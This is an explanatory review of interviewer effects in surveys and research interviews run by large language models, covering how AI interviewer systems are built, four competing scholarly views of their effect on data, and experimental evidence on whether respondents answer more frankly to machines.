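# Interviewer effects when language models conduct surveys and research interviews

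## What interviewer effects are and how an AI interviewer works

An interviewer effect is any difference in survey or interview data that comes from the interviewer rather than from what the respondent thinks or has done. For example, Chang and Krosnick (2009) reported that U.S. respondents were more likely to want the federal government to provide more help for African Americans when an interviewer asked them than when they answered without one. *Interviewer Effects in Standardized Surveys* (Ackermann-Piek, Schröder and colleagues, 2019), a guideline from the German social science institute GESIS, cites this finding as a case of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others. Survey researchers have studied interviewer effects for about a century, and they can now also study them in interviews conducted by large language models (LLMs), the programs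 behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Interviewers can distort results through bias or variance. Interviewer bias is an error in one direction, shared by all interviews or by all those of one interviewer. For example, nearly all patients will overstate how often they floss when their dentist asks, and asking more patients does not correct the error. Interviewer variance is extra spread in results because different interviewers push answers by different amounts. If a restaurant's waiters ask every table whether the meal was all right, a waiter who lingers will collect more complaints than one who is already walking away. The week's tally then depends partly on which waiter served which table, even if these effects cancel out on average. Survey statisticians measure interviewer variance with the intra-interviewer correlation, the share of the total variance in answers to a question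 that is due to which interviewer asked it.

Research on interviewer effects has focused mostly on variance. Detecting a bias that all interviewers share requires true answers for comparison, which Ackermann-Piek and colleagues note are rarely available. School grades are an exception, and Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau found in 2008 that respondents claimed a higher grade point average than they had achieved. The focus on variance makes it harder to evaluate an AI interviewer, which might push every respondent the same way.

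Interviewers also do more than ask questions. *Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) reviews research on why interviewers differ and sorts it by task: drawing up the list of people to sample, contacting and recruiting them, asking the questions, and processing the answers. Interviewers can introduce error in each task, but they can also help. They persuade reluctant people to take part, and good probing and clarifying reduce the number of unusable answers. It is hard to predict which interviewers will introduce error. Race or ethnicity, experience, interviewing style and similarity to the respondent explain some of the differences between interviewers in most studies, but the pattern varies from one survey to the next. An AI interviewer usually takes over only the asking and recording. In many published studies, a commercial online panel does the recruiting.

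### From question to answer

Survey psychologists commonly break answering a question into four steps, a model that Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski set out in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000). The respondent has to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgment from it, and report an answer.

An interviewer can affect the answer to "How many alcoholic drinks did you have last week?" at several points. A respondent may wonder whether a large glass of wine is one drink or two, and an interviewer who explains will get a different number from one who repeats the question. Recall takes time, and an interviewer who talks fast or fills the silence gives the impression that a rough figure will do. A respondent who remembers Saturday clearly but hardly any of the rest of the week has to estimate, and an interviewer who asks "So about five, then?" supplies the estimate.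 That is a leading question, one whose wording suggests the expected answer. A respondent who has counted eleven drinks may say seven out of embarrassment, because somebody is listening. The interviewer may then mishear the answer or record it in the wrong category. Software that rephrases a question, interrupts a pause or offers a summary can influence answers at the same points. Of these effects, only the embarrassment obviously depends on what the respondent takes the listener to be.

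Survey mode is the way questions and answers are delivered, such as face to face, by telephone, on a web form or in a chat. In some modes an interviewer asks the questions, and in others respondents fill in a questionnaire by themselves. Members of ADM, the German association of market and social research agencies, still used interviewers for more than half of their surveys in 2018, although doing without them is cheaper. Telephone surveys are cheaper, quicker and easier to supervise than face-to-face ones, according to *Interview Mode Effects in Drug Use Surveys*, and recorded telephone questions eliminate the interviewer's wages. Mode effects and interviewer effects can be hard to separate, since moving a survey from telephone to web removes the interviewer and also lets people read the questions instead of hearing them. An AI interview makes them even harder to separate, because no person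 is present but the software still asks questions, reacts to the answers and asks more.

In standardised interviewing, every respondent hears the same words in the same order, and interviewers use only neutral probes. A probe is a follow-up question that asks the respondent to explain, expand or confirm an answer, such as "Can you say more about that?" The aim is to hold the interviewer's contribution constant, so that differences between answers reflect differences between people. In conversational interviewing, the interviewer may rephrase, clarify and probe so that the respondent understands the question as intended. If a respondent asks what counts as a drink, a standardised interviewer replies "whatever it means to you", while a conversational interviewer gives the definition. Methodologists have long disagreed about whether this freedom improves answers or increases the interviewer's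 influence on them.

Qualitative researchers allow themselves even more freedom. In a semi-structured interview, they bring a set list of topics and choose their follow-up questions as they go. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, explain the appeal with three imagined respondents who give identical anti-immigration answers on a survey scale for different reasons. One is thinking of the housing shortage in her city. Another speaks warmly of his immigrant colleagues and has worked out his own distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third is repeating a family norm that she has never examined.

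Skilled interviewers are expensive, which keeps samples small, and the findings depend a lot on who asks the questions. Herbert Hyman made the second point in an early-1950s report for NORC, the American survey organisation, by comparing two anthropologists' accounts of the Mexican village of Tepoztlán. Robert Redfield had found a contented and well-integrated community, while Oscar Lewis found schisms, envy and distrust. Their books appeared some two decades apart, so the village itself may have changed, but Hyman also cited other such pairs.

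### One turn of an AI interview

An AI interviewer is a system in which an LLM asks the questions and responds to the answers, by text or voice. Older automated interviewers, such as recorded telephone questions, follow a prewritten script. An LLM writes each question during the interview by adding words that plausibly follow the text it has received. The model keeps no record of the conversation between questions, so before each one the surrounding software has to assemble a complete text, called the prompt, which contains the researcher's instructions and what the respondent has said so far.

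In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) print the prompt they used to run interviews on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The prompt begins with an instruction to act as a professor who specialises in qualitative interviewing, followed by an outline with the topic, a scripted opening question and a limit of around thirty questions. The general instructions come from a textbook by the sociologists Mario Small and Jessica Calarco, and call for open, non-directive follow-ups, concrete events rather than generalities, and questions about how the respondent sees the world and why. The last part of the prompt defines a few short codes. The model must output one of these codes and nothing else when the interview is over or when the respondent writes something legally or ethically problematic. The chat software scans every reply for the codes and shows a prepared closing message when it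 finds one.

The respondent now types an answer. In Geiecke and Jaravel's system the software adds it to the transcript and sends the whole text back to the model, which produces the next question almost at once. Chopra and Haaland (2023), in *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, divided the work among four components instead, which they call agents. Each is a separate call to GPT-4 with its own instructions:

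- The Security Agent compares the answer with the question and flags anything that does not belong in an interview, such as an attempt to give the chatbot new orders. The respondent then sees a polite request to rephrase or decline, and more than five flags end the interview.
- The Probing Agent writes follow-up questions within a topic.
- The Topic Agent writes the question that opens the next topic.
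- The History Agent condenses the topics already covered into a summary for the two agents that write questions.

The summary keeps the prompts short, but later questions cannot build on a remark that the History Agent leaves out.

The interviewer must then decide whether to probe further or move on. Chopra and Haaland set the number of questions in advance. Their interviews asked Americans why they owned no stocks, and the software allowed five probes on the stated reasons, five questions on other barriers, three on an imagined investment, and two on what would have to change. Every respondent gets the same number of questions, including those who run out of things to say after two. *AInterviewer*, an open-source platform from Copenhagen (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026), gives the decision to an LLM that returns only yes or no. The LLM checks before each probe whether the respondent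 has refused to answer, and after each probe whether there have been enough follow-ups on the current question. Geiecke and Jaravel use a single model to make the decision and write the questions.

The more a system leaves to the model, the more an interview depends on which model is running. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before Wuttke and colleagues began their fieldwork in autumn 2025. With the prompts they had tuned for GPT-4o, the newer model lost track of the conversation in pre-tests and asked so many probes that interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. Evidently, one cannot move a prompt to a different model and expect it to work as before, the way one can hand a questionnaire to a different interviewer.

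These systems rely mostly on instructions to keep their wording neutral. Chopra and Haaland told the Probing Agent to prefer "how", "what" and "why" to questions a respondent could answer with yes or no. Geiecke and Jaravel instruct the model in their prompt to "never suggest possible answers to a question, not even a broad theme". Models do not always follow instructions, and Geiecke and Jaravel concede that current ones have trouble with a rule as simple as one question per message. None of the three systems has a separate component that checks a finished probe for leading wording before the respondent sees it. Chopra and Haaland did try something close. Three models each proposed a question, one to clarify, one to go deeper and one to broaden the talk, and a fourth model picked among them. The questions improved, but the wait grew to between 15 and 20 seconds, which they judged too long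 for a chat. The median wait in the version they used was about six seconds. Wuttke and colleagues focused on testing beforehand. Research assistants posed as difficult respondents who talked nonsense or tried to sabotage the interview, and recorded the model's lapses on a checklist.

An AI interviewer's questions are also partly random, so two respondents who type identical answers can receive different follow-up questions. Chopra and Haaland describe the interviewer as a probability distribution over possible questions, given the conversation so far. The model draws one question from that distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw can stray from the most likely wording. Wuttke and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8 for their text interviews; zero would have made the output nearly repeatable.

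A voice interviewer adds speech recognition before the language model and speech synthesis after it. In the interviews behind *Agora* (2026), a tool for teaching people to find consensus, the software waits for a pause, OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the speech, GPT-4o writes the next question and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well such systems work; three of its four authors work at the company VKL Research, and one of them led a field study that the review relies on. Good speech recognition gets about 5% of English words wrong on recordings, but nearly 11% on average when transcribing live speech. These errors matter little when the software can match a garbled reply to a list of valid options, but much more when the question is open. Transcription also removes tone of voice, so the model that writes the follow-up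 cannot distinguish a weary "fine" from a cheerful one.

Tirumala and colleagues thought that models which process speech directly, without converting it to text, were still too slow for interviews. Within weeks, Wuttke and colleagues were using one, OpenAI's GPT Realtime, in interviews where either side could interrupt the other. In pre-tests, some respondents felt that the system interrupted while they were still thinking, which cut short recall, one of the four steps. The researchers changed the turn-taking settings, and most participants in the main study found the timing reasonable. Deciding how many seconds of silence count as the end of an answer is part of an interviewer's work, even when it is a technical setting.

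### Fixed questions or free ones

The published systems differ most in how much of the interview the researcher writes. In Chopra and Haaland's system, the researcher gives the models a broad aim for each topic, such as exploring what keeps the respondent out of the stock market, and the models write the questions. Only the opening question and the two closing ones are the same for everyone. Every other question, including the one that introduces a new topic, depends on what the respondent has already said.

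AInterviewer limits the model's role in the interview. The researcher writes the main questions and fixes their order, and the software can put them to each respondent word for word. The model writes only the probes, for which the researcher may supply examples. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), who used an early version of the system in *Can AI interview?*, explain that this keeps the interview anchored in questions that the researcher can justify "theoretically, epistemologically, and ethically".

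In this design, differences in wording cannot explain why two respondents answer a main question differently, whereas in a free design the researcher has to check the transcripts to find out whether they do. The drawback is that a fixed question may cover something the respondent explained five minutes earlier, and a respondent who notices will wonder whether anyone is paying attention. Gårdhus and colleagues address this with another yes-or-no check, which runs before each main question and determines whether the respondent has already answered it. If so, a reformulating component can add a transition or rewrite the question around the earlier remark. Turning on the rewriting makes the conversation smoother but loses some of the comparability the design was meant to provide. In the version that Guven and colleagues ran, the system skipped the question instead, so a wrong "yes" from the checker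 would leave a gap in the data.

A constrained design does not guarantee good behaviour either. On the first day of Guven and colleagues' experiment, the AI interviewer repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long off-topic passages. Guven and colleagues discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. They had chosen OpenHermes 2.5, a small model by current standards, because it runs on a university's own computers, so confidential answers do not go to a commercial provider. It also stays the same from one interview to the next, whereas a provider may update a commercial model mid-study without notice.

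By December 2026 AI interviewers were being used well beyond methods research. At NORC, Sepulvado (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested chatbots that probed 1,800 web-survey participants for fuller answers and categorised those answers during the interview. Valli (2026), in *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, compared spoken and typed answers across 252 interviews. Political researchers have used AI interviewers with voters, and Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed 422 people this way in the week before the 2024 French legislative election. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked nearly 81,000 people about their hopes for AI, according to Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (2026). Employers are adopting the method too. Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, reported an experiment in which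 either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed 70,000 applicants for real jobs. The San Francisco start-up Sona8 told Mitchell (2026), in *Sona8 launches AI voice agents for staff interviews*, that it had conducted more than 10,000 interviews with employees of over 20 organisations. Most of the published experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024. One of the more recent exceptions is *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026), a project that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to ask people about their moment-to-moment experience.

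## Four views of what an AI interviewer does to the data

Published arguments about AI interviewers fall roughly into four views, though some people hold more than one. The views differ on how to interpret, for example, an interview in which a man tells a chatbot that he wants less immigration and, after several follow-up questions, has given four reasons and feels more strongly than when he began. On the first view, he said what he would have hidden from a human interviewer. On the second, the questions may have led him to build a case he did not have before. On the third, the transcript may be a good guide to his reasons, but it doesn't measure how many people agree with him. On the fourth, a person in the room might have noticed something the chatbot missed, perhaps that he was mostly talking about a daughter who had moved away.

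### Nobody there to judge

The optimistic view is that if people understate their drinking because they are embarrassed in front of an interviewer, removing the human listener should remove the motive. A review by Tirumala and colleagues draws on research going back to the 1990s, which suggests that people are more forthcoming about sensitive topics in an automated survey than with a human interviewer. But with the older recorded telephone surveys, people usually answer by pressing keys, researchers have to rewrite the questions to fit the keypad, and someone who missed part of a question usually cannot have just that part repeated. Tirumala and colleagues, most of them from VKL Research, which develops AI telephone interviewers, think LLMs make most of these compromises unnecessary. The software can read out a question as the researcher wrote it, repeat the options on request, and ask again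 when someone answers "liberal" and the choices are "somewhat liberal" and "very liberal".

Respondents have no reason to relax unless they know that no human is listening. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), a field test with members of an American survey panel, people learned at the start of the call that they were speaking to an AI and could end the survey at that point.

The other attraction is consistency. Human interviewers differ in patience, in their opinions and in how tired they are by the last call of the day. Geiecke and Jaravel keep the instructions on interviewing style fixed and change only the topic and outline, so interviews about voting and about what gives life meaning should be conducted in the same way. They also expect better answers than an open text box would get. Open questions do not suggest answers the way a list of options does, and follow-ups keep that advantage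 as long as they are not leading. Follow-ups can also draw out specifics, hold people's attention and help them work out what they think. Because the software can run thousands of interviews, researchers can compare groups, which a qualitative study with thirty participants rarely allows.

Jaravel told Fast Company Middle East (*AI bots could be a new tool*, 2024) that many participants preferred the chatbot because "they feel like the AI is a non-judgmental entity". That explains why people liked the interview, but it does not show that their answers were truer. The participants had also signed up through Prolific, an online panel, and knew beforehand that a chatbot would interview them. *AI Telephone Surveying* likewise drew its sample from people who had not opted out of automated surveys. Both groups probably include few people who dislike talking to machines.

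The optimists acknowledge limits to their claims. Jaravel agrees that ethnographers' in-depth interviews are far superior to anything the chatbot can do, and compares it with static online questionnaires instead. Tirumala and colleagues accept that rapport matters for getting people to open up in qualitative interviews, and that software may need to detect and express emotion to build it. This is in tension with the argument from embarrassment, because a warmer machine could undo the gain if people open up because nobody is there. If they open up because they feel understood, current systems lack the main quality needed.

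### An interviewer with habits of its own

Like a human interviewer, the software selects which remark to follow up, words the question, perhaps adds "That makes sense", and at some point moves on. Critics worry that an LLM does this in characteristic ways that carry over to every interview. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, the report of a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) tie the risk to how much freedom the software has. They consider it low when the software only switches between text and voice, moderate when it translates or paraphrases, and high when it writes new questions or changes the course of the survey. Any system that composes its own probes is therefore high risk.

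The task force worries most that flexibility, the main selling point of these systems, also makes interviews harder to compare. Small differences in tone, emphasis or timing could distort some people's answers more than others', and a turn of phrase could signal approval that nobody intended. Human interviewers do these things too, but call-centre supervisors can listen in on them, while AI interviews usually run with nobody monitoring them.

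An AI interviewer's work is also harder to check afterwards than a questionnaire, which anyone can read and object to. Nobody can feasibly read every conversation in a large AI study, reconstruct how the software adapted to each person, or rerun the study and get the same questions. Most current systems also depend on proprietary models, as Gårdhus and colleagues point out, so researchers do not control the part that writes the questions. A defender could answer that AI interviews at least leave a complete transcript, and that a researcher who finds a fault in the prompt can correct it for every later interview at once. This helps with faults that somebody finds, but does little about a pattern that looks normal in each transcript and matters only because it occurs in all of them.

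Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, raise a problem that neutral wording would not solve. They draw on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people answer opinion questions from whatever considerations are most recent and accessible in memory. An interviewer who keeps asking for reasons changes which considerations are accessible. The respondent deliberates, and his answer afterwards may differ from the one he would have given without the follow-up questions. Austin and colleagues say this leaves researchers with "no clear answer about which constitutes a 'true' attitude". Geiecke and Jaravel count it as a benefit when an interview helps people clarify their thoughts, but it is a source of error for anyone trying to measure what the public thought before the interview.

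Austin and colleagues tested this on Engage, a platform made by CloudResearch, where one of them works. In their December 2024 experiment, opinions became slightly more extreme after AI follow-up questions. Asking a fixed question, "why do you hold this position", seemed to shift answers in the same direction, though less clearly, so part of the effect may come from giving reasons rather than from the AI. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to find out whether respondents were open to counter-arguments, which a standardised interviewer would not ask about.

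The same experiment only partly supports the charge of bad habits. The chatbot often broke its instructions, but mostly by asking double-barrelled questions, which put two questions in one. Austin and colleagues distinguish these formal lapses from biasing ones, such as arguing with the respondent. They found few biasing lapses, but relied largely on another LLM to look for them.

*Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) extends the worry about changed opinions beyond interviewing, warning that AI can blur the line between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. Its most serious warning is about AI-generated answers that replace people's own, a different practice from using software to ask the questions.

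### One more instrument

Wuttke and colleagues argue that a questionnaire can only record the considerations its designers thought to include, and that its answer options can suggest ideas respondents didn't already have. In a conversation, the respondent chooses the starting point, and the researcher can see which arguments come up unprompted, how one leads to another, and where the account becomes vague or contradictory.

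But a questionnaire is better at establishing how many people support a policy, how strongly, and whether that has changed since last year. It also collects facts quickly. Wuttke and colleagues propose a division of labour in which AI interviewers replace neither questionnaires nor human qualitative researchers, whom they credit with "unique empathic qualities". A ministry that wants to know how many Germans favour tighter border controls should use a survey scale. If it wants to know why people reached the same point on that scale in such different ways, and needs to compare hundreds of people, it should use an AI interviewer.

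Soubhik Barari, Sepulvado and their colleagues at NORC give the software a smaller role. They keep the ordinary web questionnaire and add a chatbot to the open questions, where it can use three kinds of probe. A confirmation probe checks whether the software has put an answer in the right category ("Just to confirm, did you mean ...?"). An elaboration probe asks for more detail, and a relevance probe brings an off-topic respondent back to the question. Barari and colleagues advise researchers to pretest to find the questions that attract vague answers, and to probe only where the analysis needs the extra precision. Each probe takes effort to answer, particularly on a phone.

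They have other concerns about the technology. An LLM can misapply its instructions while sounding confident, and respondents tend to accept a category that the chatbot proposes even when it is wrong, which is a form of acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. Barari also belongs to the AAPOR task force, which, despite its warnings, calls AI interviewers a credible addition to existing methods.

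Wuttke and colleagues distinguish their project from NORC's by arguing that adding probes to a questionnaire improves the questionnaire, while a full conversation produces a different kind of data. This distinction makes their position harder to defend, because they want to compare how groups of people reason, and that requires interviews that are alike in the ways that matter. If the software probes the housing worries of left-wing respondents but not those of right-wing respondents, the groups will appear to reason differently. The task force's questions about comparability therefore still apply, even if the instrument's uses are limited.

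### An interview takes two people

Qualitative researchers in the interpretive tradition, who study the meaning people give to their experiences, think the interviewer and participant work out an account together, and that who they are affects the result. They therefore reject the other camps' assumption that an interview collects opinions the participant already holds. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) describes the interviewer as "implicated in the process of assembling knowledge". The paper mainly criticizes the use of LLMs to play research participants, but its account of the interview applies just as well when an LLM asks the questions.

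Kelley Cotter, Ankolika De and Priya Kumar, who do interview research on digital technologies, make the most direct case against AI interviewers in an essay for The Conversation responding to Anthropic's study of hopes for AI. Their argument depends on positionality, a researcher's standing in relation to the people being studied, which comes from things like class, gender, beliefs and life history. Someone who grew up poor may find it easier to talk about debt and public assistance with a person from a similar background. A survey methodologist would call that an interviewer effect and try to remove it, but Cotter, De and Kumar regard it as part of how understanding comes about.

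Good qualitative researchers practise reflexivity, which means examining how their own background and choices affect the work and telling readers about it. When Cotter, De and Kumar interview students, for example, they consider how being professors affects the conversation. They argue that nobody can give readers the same account of an AI interview, because an LLM has no life history and cannot reflect on how the respondent perceives it. Lacking a social position does not make the software neutral, because its training data carry the stereotypes of the time. They quote the sociologist Douglas Ezzy, for whom good interviews are about "communion, not conquest", and conclude that AI interviewers can generate qualitative data without conducting qualitative inquiry.

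The essay is weaker where it claims that software working from fixed instructions does not converse as a human researcher does. Instructions are not a script, and the systems in the previous section compose each question from the respondent's earlier answers. Human interviewers also bring a topic guide. The argument from positionality does not need this claim. Geiecke and Jaravel themselves quote the textbook behind their prompt as saying that the qualitative researcher "not only collects the data but also produces the data". If so, replacing the researcher changes the data, however well the replacement phrases its questions.

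Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Andrew Gillen, who teaches engineering at Northeastern University, told EdSurge, in the article that Fast Company Middle East republished, that a bot has nothing at stake in the conversation and that this alone will change the responses. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023) comes from researchers who built an interviewing chatbot. They remain optimistic about chatbots for studies that do not need rich answers, but think that automation leaves out "the human researcher as an instrument", along with that person's accumulated knowledge and insight. The preprint *Uses and Misuses of Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* describes the researcher's developing judgment as inseparable from the method in both data collection and analysis.

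Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing*, found that working interviewers were divided. Their participants, mostly early in their research careers, each led an interview while a co-interviewer asked follow-up questions written by GPT-4o. They learned only afterwards where the questions came from. One participant thought it was disrespectful for an AI to question a human being. A minority said that AI often asks appropriate questions and can make fewer mistakes than people, especially with a human ready to step in.

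Experiments cannot refute the interpretive position as a whole, because a high rating for a transcript will not persuade someone who thinks the transcript is only part of what an interview produces. They can test some of what its holders expect, such as that people confide less without a shared background. Scale is a separate difficulty. A reader commenting on the essay by Cotter, De and Kumar largely agreed with it, but asked what researchers should do when a study needs thousands of interviews in many languages. *AI and Interviews*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, notes that interviewers have always adopted new technology, from tape recorders to video calls, and expects them to adopt AI as well. It asks how they can do so without giving up the pursuit of meaning.

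### Seven questions that divide them

Few of these writers have addressed all seven of the questions below, so some of the predictions are inferences from their arguments.

**Frankness.** Geiecke and Jaravel and the VKL developers expect people to admit more to a machine, especially about embarrassing or politically divisive subjects. The AAPOR task force accepts that AI may suit sensitive topics, but fears that people who feel misled about what happens to their data will lose trust. The question matters less to Wuttke, Barari and their colleagues, since both groups value the software mainly for getting people to explain their reasons more fully. Cotter, De and Kumar would expect some people to say less to a machine, particularly those who open up to somebody with a similar past.

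Optimists predict less error when one model conducts every interview, because the differences between human interviewers disappear. The task force's argument implies that the model could instead slant every interview in the same way, with no second interviewer to reveal it. For Wuttke and colleagues, the effect depends on the model and prompt, as they learned when instructions tuned for GPT-4o failed on GPT-5. Interpretive researchers would not count all the differences between human interviewers as error.

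**The interviewer's apparent identity.** If people feel unjudged because no human is present, a plain chatbot should produce hardly any effects of race, gender or class. Even Tirumala and colleagues expect problems when researchers choose a voice to suit each respondent, which could work much like sending different human interviewers. Rothschild and colleagues warn that an agent built to act like a best friend may probe well but still introduce bias, because it acts differently with each person. Wuttke and colleagues expect voice and text to differ enough to need separate testing. Cotter, De and Kumar suspect that a chatbot that poses as a woman when interviewing women would put people off.

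**Leading questions.** Geiecke and Jaravel expect careful instructions to keep follow-up questions open-ended. The task force expects the AI to lead respondents through its tone and small signs of approval. Austin and colleagues would look for clumsy questions before slanted ones, and Barari and colleagues see the danger in yes-or-no confirmations. In the interpretive view, every question reflects a perspective, and the problem is that nobody can explain why an LLM pursued one remark and ignored another.

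**Changes in opinions and memories.** Austin and colleagues predict that the interview will alter some of the opinions it records and make them a little more extreme. Geiecke and Jaravel would describe much of this change as people finding words for views they already held. On Wuttke and colleagues' division of labour, the change should matter little to a study of how people reason, and more to an estimate of public support. Their own participants talked to the AI before filling in the survey on migration, so if Austin and colleagues are right, the conversation may have affected the survey answers too. Interpretive researchers expect interviews to change people and want the researcher to say how.

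**Depth.** Jaravel predicts that AI interviews will produce more depth than open text boxes and come close to an average human expert, but not to the best ones. Wuttke and colleagues also rank them below experts but think they are good enough for large samples. The task force reports that AI interviewers build less rapport and ask weaker follow-up questions than human interviewers, and expects that to change as people get used to the technology. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) argues that AI cannot reproduce the empathy and rapport that rich interviews require. If so, software could only support human interviewers.

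**Who takes part.** Geiecke and Jaravel hope a conversation will hold people's attention better than an empty text box. Barari and colleagues expect extra probes to drive some people away, and warn that respondents may use AI to write their answers. The task force sees a chance of higher completion rates and a risk of backlash. The interviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study worried about people unused to technology, comparing them to callers who get nowhere with automated customer service because they do not know the right keywords. They also thought people with very private experiences might not trust an interview with an AI present.

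## Do people answer more frankly to a machine?

In *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (2007), Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan reviewed the research and concluded that people who misreport sensitive information mostly do so on purpose. For example, a man who counts eleven drinks may change the number to seven when he has to tell someone. Some people want to avoid embarrassment in front of the interviewer, while others fear what might happen if the answer reached someone else, such as an employer or the police. Respondents with nothing embarrassing to report have little reason to change their answers.

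A machine interviewer can reduce only some causes of inaccurate answers. Respondents should feel less embarrassed if no person is listening, but they may still fear the consequences of answering frankly, because a transcript exists and somebody owns it. A machine also cannot correct self-deception. A man who wrongly believes he is a light drinker will give the same wrong number to a human interviewer, a web form and a chatbot.

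People give more flattering answers about themselves over a video call than on a web form, even though the interviewer is not in the room. It seems to be enough that someone hears the answer and could think less of the person giving it, even without showing disapproval. For AI interviewers, the open question is whether people respond the same way to software that listens, replies and asks follow-up questions.

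### Experiments with older machines

Survey researchers were testing this idea long before chatbots. Tourangeau and Smith (1996), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, compared three ways of asking more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois, about sex, drugs and other sensitive subjects. In one group, an interviewer asked the questions and typed the answers into a laptop. People in the other two groups typed their own answers, after either reading the questions on the laptop or hearing them through headphones.

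Men usually report far more sexual partners than women do, which cannot be right for a whole population, since every heterosexual pairing adds one partner to each side. Tourangeau and Smith found that this gap narrowed when people typed their own answers instead of telling an interviewer. More people also admitted to using illegal drugs, especially those who heard the questions through headphones. Tourangeau and Smith could not check any individual's answer, but the narrower gap is good evidence of franker reporting, because honest answers would have to converge. They also found that a list of options weighted towards low numbers drew lower counts than one weighted towards high numbers, so a question can still influence answers when no interviewer is listening.

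Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau's 2008 study, in which graduates claimed better grades than they had earned, checked each person's answers against university records. The researchers randomly assigned recent graduates to a telephone interviewer, a recorded voice on the telephone or a web questionnaire, and asked about things people like to mention and things they would rather not, such as failing grades. Graduates made the most admissions and gave the most accurate answers on the web, and made the fewest and gave the least accurate to the human interviewer, with the recorded voice in between. Because the university held records for everyone in the sample, the researchers could also see whether different kinds of graduates had answered in each mode, which most comparisons of survey modes cannot do.

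The ranking matters for AI interviewers because the recorded voice was also a machine, yet it did worse than a silent form. Tirumala and colleagues cite two other studies of recorded telephone surveys. In a 2009 study, people gave more extreme positive answers to a recorded voice than in other modes, and a 2021 study found more misreporting and more skipped questions. Some of these effects may come from pressing keys and forgetting the options, problems that an LLM would reduce.

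Advocates of AI interviewing most often cite the experiment in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Gale Lucas and colleagues. In it, 239 people talked about their health and feelings with a virtual human, an animated woman on a screen. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled her and others that a person did. Those who thought it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and less effort to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. Everyone saw the same character, so the difference came from what people believed was controlling her. There were no records to check their disclosures against.

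In *Why Do Survey Respondents Disclose More When Computers Ask the Questions?* (Lind, Schober and colleagues, 2013), 235 participants answered a human interviewer, a computer that only played her voice, or one of two computer-animated interviewers that also used her voice. One animated interviewer had livelier facial movements than the other. On most of the questions where the voice-only computer drew more admissions than the human did, it also drew more than either animated interviewer. So a face may remove some of the extra candour people show a computer, whether or not they believe a person is behind it.

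To separate the effect of the medium from that of the interviewer, Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 634 iPhone users to answer 32 questions by text message or by voice, asked by either a human or an automated system. People disclosed more by text than by voice, whether the interviewer was human or automated. They also rounded their numbers less by text. These results leave open whether text is better for open questions, where a long answer is easier to speak than to type. Tirumala and colleagues cite a 2024 study as evidence that some people are more forthcoming by voice than on a web form.

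Berzelak and Vehovar (2018), in *Mode Effects on Socially Desirable Responding in Web Surveys*, cautiously conclude that web surveys generally produce fewer answers that flatter the respondent than telephone or face-to-face surveys do, though the advantage depends on how researchers run the survey, the context and who responds. The web form is therefore the right benchmark for an AI interviewer, because a chatbot that gets franker answers than a human may still do no better than a cheaper web questionnaire.

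### Fourteen per cent or twenty-three

The UK Skills and Employment Survey shows that an interviewer's presence can make a large difference to people's answers. Since 1986, its interviewers have visited people at home about every five years to ask about their jobs. In 2024 the researchers also ran a parallel survey online. *Qui pose la question ?* (Guillaud, 2026), quoting a Financial Times column by Sarah O'Connor, reports that 14% of those interviewed face to face were dissatisfied with their job, against 23% of those who answered online. The face-to-face figure in 2012 was 17%, so dissatisfaction appears to have fallen slightly by 2024 if the comparison uses home visits, but to have risen considerably if it uses the web survey.

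Francis Green, an emeritus professor at University College London who works on the survey, attributes the gap to people sometimes being more positive when a human interviews them. But the two surveys also reached different people. Butt, Jessop and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much that mattered by comparing the two surveys on 312 questions. Their report, *Skills and Employment Survey 2024*, comes from the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), which did the fieldwork, and accompanying tables give the estimates for each question.

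For the home visits, NatCen drew random addresses, and its interviewers interviewed 2,824 people, about 32% of the eligible people they found. For the online survey, it invited members of its standing panel, and 1,892 of them in Great Britain finished both parts. Of those invited, 64% took part in the first wave. The online response rate was about 5% of everyone originally approached to join the panel, because most of those people were not on the panel by then.

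Butt and colleagues first weighted both samples to match the working population by age, sex, occupation, region, education and ethnicity. The home visits had reached too many women and graduates and too few young people and Londoners, and the weights removed nearly all of this imbalance. They then added statistical controls for marital status, children, health, type of contract, working hours, working from home and several other factors. Of the 312 questions, 233 showed a notable difference between the surveys before the controls and 231 did afterwards. The controls changed the size or significance of the gap on about a quarter of the questions, widening some gaps and narrowing others.

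The direction of the gaps is more informative. The researchers could identify the more flattering or positive answer for 167 questions. People online were less likely to choose that answer on 81% of these, and the difference was statistically significant on 63%. On 10%, people online were significantly more likely to choose it. Differences in who took part would not obviously produce such a lopsided pattern. Reluctance to answer frankly in person barely showed up as missing data, because people gave the interviewer a different answer rather than none. "Don't know" answers averaged 0.2% face to face and 0.1% online, and refusals were close to zero.

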